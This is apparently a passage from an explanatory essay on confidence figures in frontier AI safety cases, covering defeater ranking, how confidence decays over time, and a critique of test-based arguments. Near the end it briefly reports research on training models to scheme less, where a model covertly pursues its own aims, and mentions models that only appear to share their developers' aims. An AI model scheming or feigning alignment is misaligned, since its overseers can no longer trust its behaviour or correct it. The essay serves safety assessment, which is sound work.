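The team would therefore investigate late detection first. That is sensible here, but the formula can rank defeaters badly because it adds probability to impact. A defeater that has no effect on the result, but is 90% likely to be sustained and has an effort of 0.6, scores (0.9 + 0) / 0.6 = 1.5 and goes to the top of the list.

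The formula also measures a defeater's impact by what happens if the team refutes it, but gives priority to defeaters the team will probably fail to refute. It would make more sense to estimate how much confidence would fall if the defeater were sustained, multiply that by the probability of that happening, and divide by the effort. A harmless defeater would then score zero. Barrett and colleagues do recommend checking how sensitive the ranking is to the weights and acknowledge that the method ignores connections between defeaters.

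### What should the decision maker see?

The executives or officials who decide on a release may have little technical background and little time. Barrett and colleagues propose giving them a diagram with four separate ratings: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence. A short text should explain the diagram and define terms such as "unacceptable risk", for example as a specified chance of losing more than a given sum.

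Keeping the ratings separate prevents one figure from standing in for the whole case. In their example, the calculated confidence is low. They think this is realistic for a cyber safety case under Assurance 2.0, and they expect a decision maker to ask why it is low. The evidence may be poor, or the argument may only be long, with the rule multiplying many small doubts. The other ratings help to distinguish these explanations.

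They define high scientific agreement as agreement among assessors with different incentives, such as the developer and a regulator. By that definition, agreement among 50 instances of one model should not count, so a developer who used such a panel should disclose it beside the diagram.

They also advise that the report state the chance that a risk will happen, because people accept a risk more readily when told it has a 90% chance of not happening than when told it has a 10% chance of happening. The developer should also test the diagrams on the kind of people who will use them, in a randomised trial if possible, to check that those people understand the message.

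Barrett and colleagues conclude that confidence figures are hard to justify, but that producing them can improve the safety case. In their example, they had to ask what the monitoring would consist of before they could put a figure on detection. They considered combining an automated search of criminal chat groups with reports from companies' security teams, and saw that the value of the reports depended on how many attacks the search would miss. A developer could use that insight without calculating a top-level figure.

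It is less clear that the numbers were necessary. Writing out the sideclaims and looking for defeaters would have raised many of the same questions, and the study had no comparison group that did only this. The numbers did show which defeater affected the result more, and how unrealistic the inputs would have to be for the result to reach 95%.

### How quickly does the figure go out of date?

A confidence figure applies to one system in one set of conditions. Suppose a developer has 95% confidence in a claim at release. Every three months, there is a 5% chance that something makes a true claim false without anyone noticing, such as a software update or a new way to use the model. Two years later, confidence should be

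0.95 × 0.95⁸ = 63%

No test has failed in the meantime. If the developer still quotes 95%, readers will think the claim is much safer than it is.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest increasing the uncertain share as evidence gets older, until someone checks again. This is a good use of subjective logic, because old evidence should make us less sure of a claim without making us think it false. They leave the rate of increase to future work. A steady rate may suit a cone detector if its surroundings change slowly, but frontier AI can change abruptly, such as when someone connects a model to new tools or attackers learn how to get much more out of it.

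A new model can make the whole argument obsolete. Barrett and colleagues judged the systems of their time to be at level 2 of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, where a model shows early signs of dangerous abilities but is not yet reliable enough to be of much use to an attacker. They thought an inability argument might be adequate at that level, but expected more capable models to need arguments about control and then about trustworthiness. The claim that such a model lacks the ability is false, so any confidence calculated from that claim is irrelevant, and the developer can't just lower the old figure by a few points.

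The inputs also go out of date. GPT-4o-mini's training data ended in October 2023, 16 months before the study appeared. Its estimate of whether cyber risks would outpace monitoring was therefore based on older information about both, unless the prompt supplied newer facts. Each figure should be recorded with a date, the exact version of the system and a list of events that would require a new assessment. Much of that list can be drawn from the argument's sideclaims, because it should include any change that could make one of them false.

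### Is the argument underneath good enough?

A calculation can't repair a weak argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how AI researchers write safety cases for frontier models, and their criticism applies directly to the cyber template. They point out that the claim about new kinds of attack has evidence but no argument explaining why the evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues partly fill this gap with their account of detection, revision and removal, and the weak figure for detection was exposed only because they did so.

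Feakins and colleagues mainly object that these safety cases start too late. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case during design, identify hazards, reduce the risk from each, and keep the case up to date until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the evidence. Frontier AI cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe because the developers tested it and found no dangerous behaviour.

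Tests of one finished model tend to share weaknesses. If the testers don't know how to bring out a hidden ability, all their tests may miss it, and multiplying the doubts as though the tests were independent would greatly overstate confidence. Evidence from development could be more diverse. Feakins and colleagues give an example that covers weapons-related abilities and models that only appear to share their developers' aims. They divide the evidence into development, deployment and the period after deployment. One possible measure during development is to remove dangerous material from the training data.

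They also expect many quantitative methods to work poorly on systems as uncertain and unpredictable as frontier models. Their example is formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of software. Formal methods are very different from the confidence calculations in Bayesian networks or Assurance 2.0, so the example provides little evidence about whether those calculations will transfer to frontier AI. They do expect some techniques from established industries to carry over.

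Current practice in frontier AI provides little basis for the calculations. Feakins and colleagues describe most of the analysis in frontier AI safety cases as qualitative. Developers publish system cards, which report a model's risks and the measures against them, and some set capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards. These levels resemble the Safety Integrity Levels of older industries, but they come from companies' voluntary commitments rather than an industry standard. Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidance on how frontier developers should assess confidence.

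Some developers publish measured rates, which readers could mistake for confidence. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on training to reduce scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. The training cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. That rate is part of a claim, like the failure rate of a shutdown system. Confidence that it will stay below 1% in real use is a separate figure, which depends on how well the tests represent that use.

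The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers have theories that predict how a change to an engine part will affect its strength, while developers can't yet predict nearly as well how a change to the training data will affect what a model can do. Developers therefore have to test the finished model. Evidence from development is still worth including, because filtering the training data and testing the model are likely to fail for different reasons.
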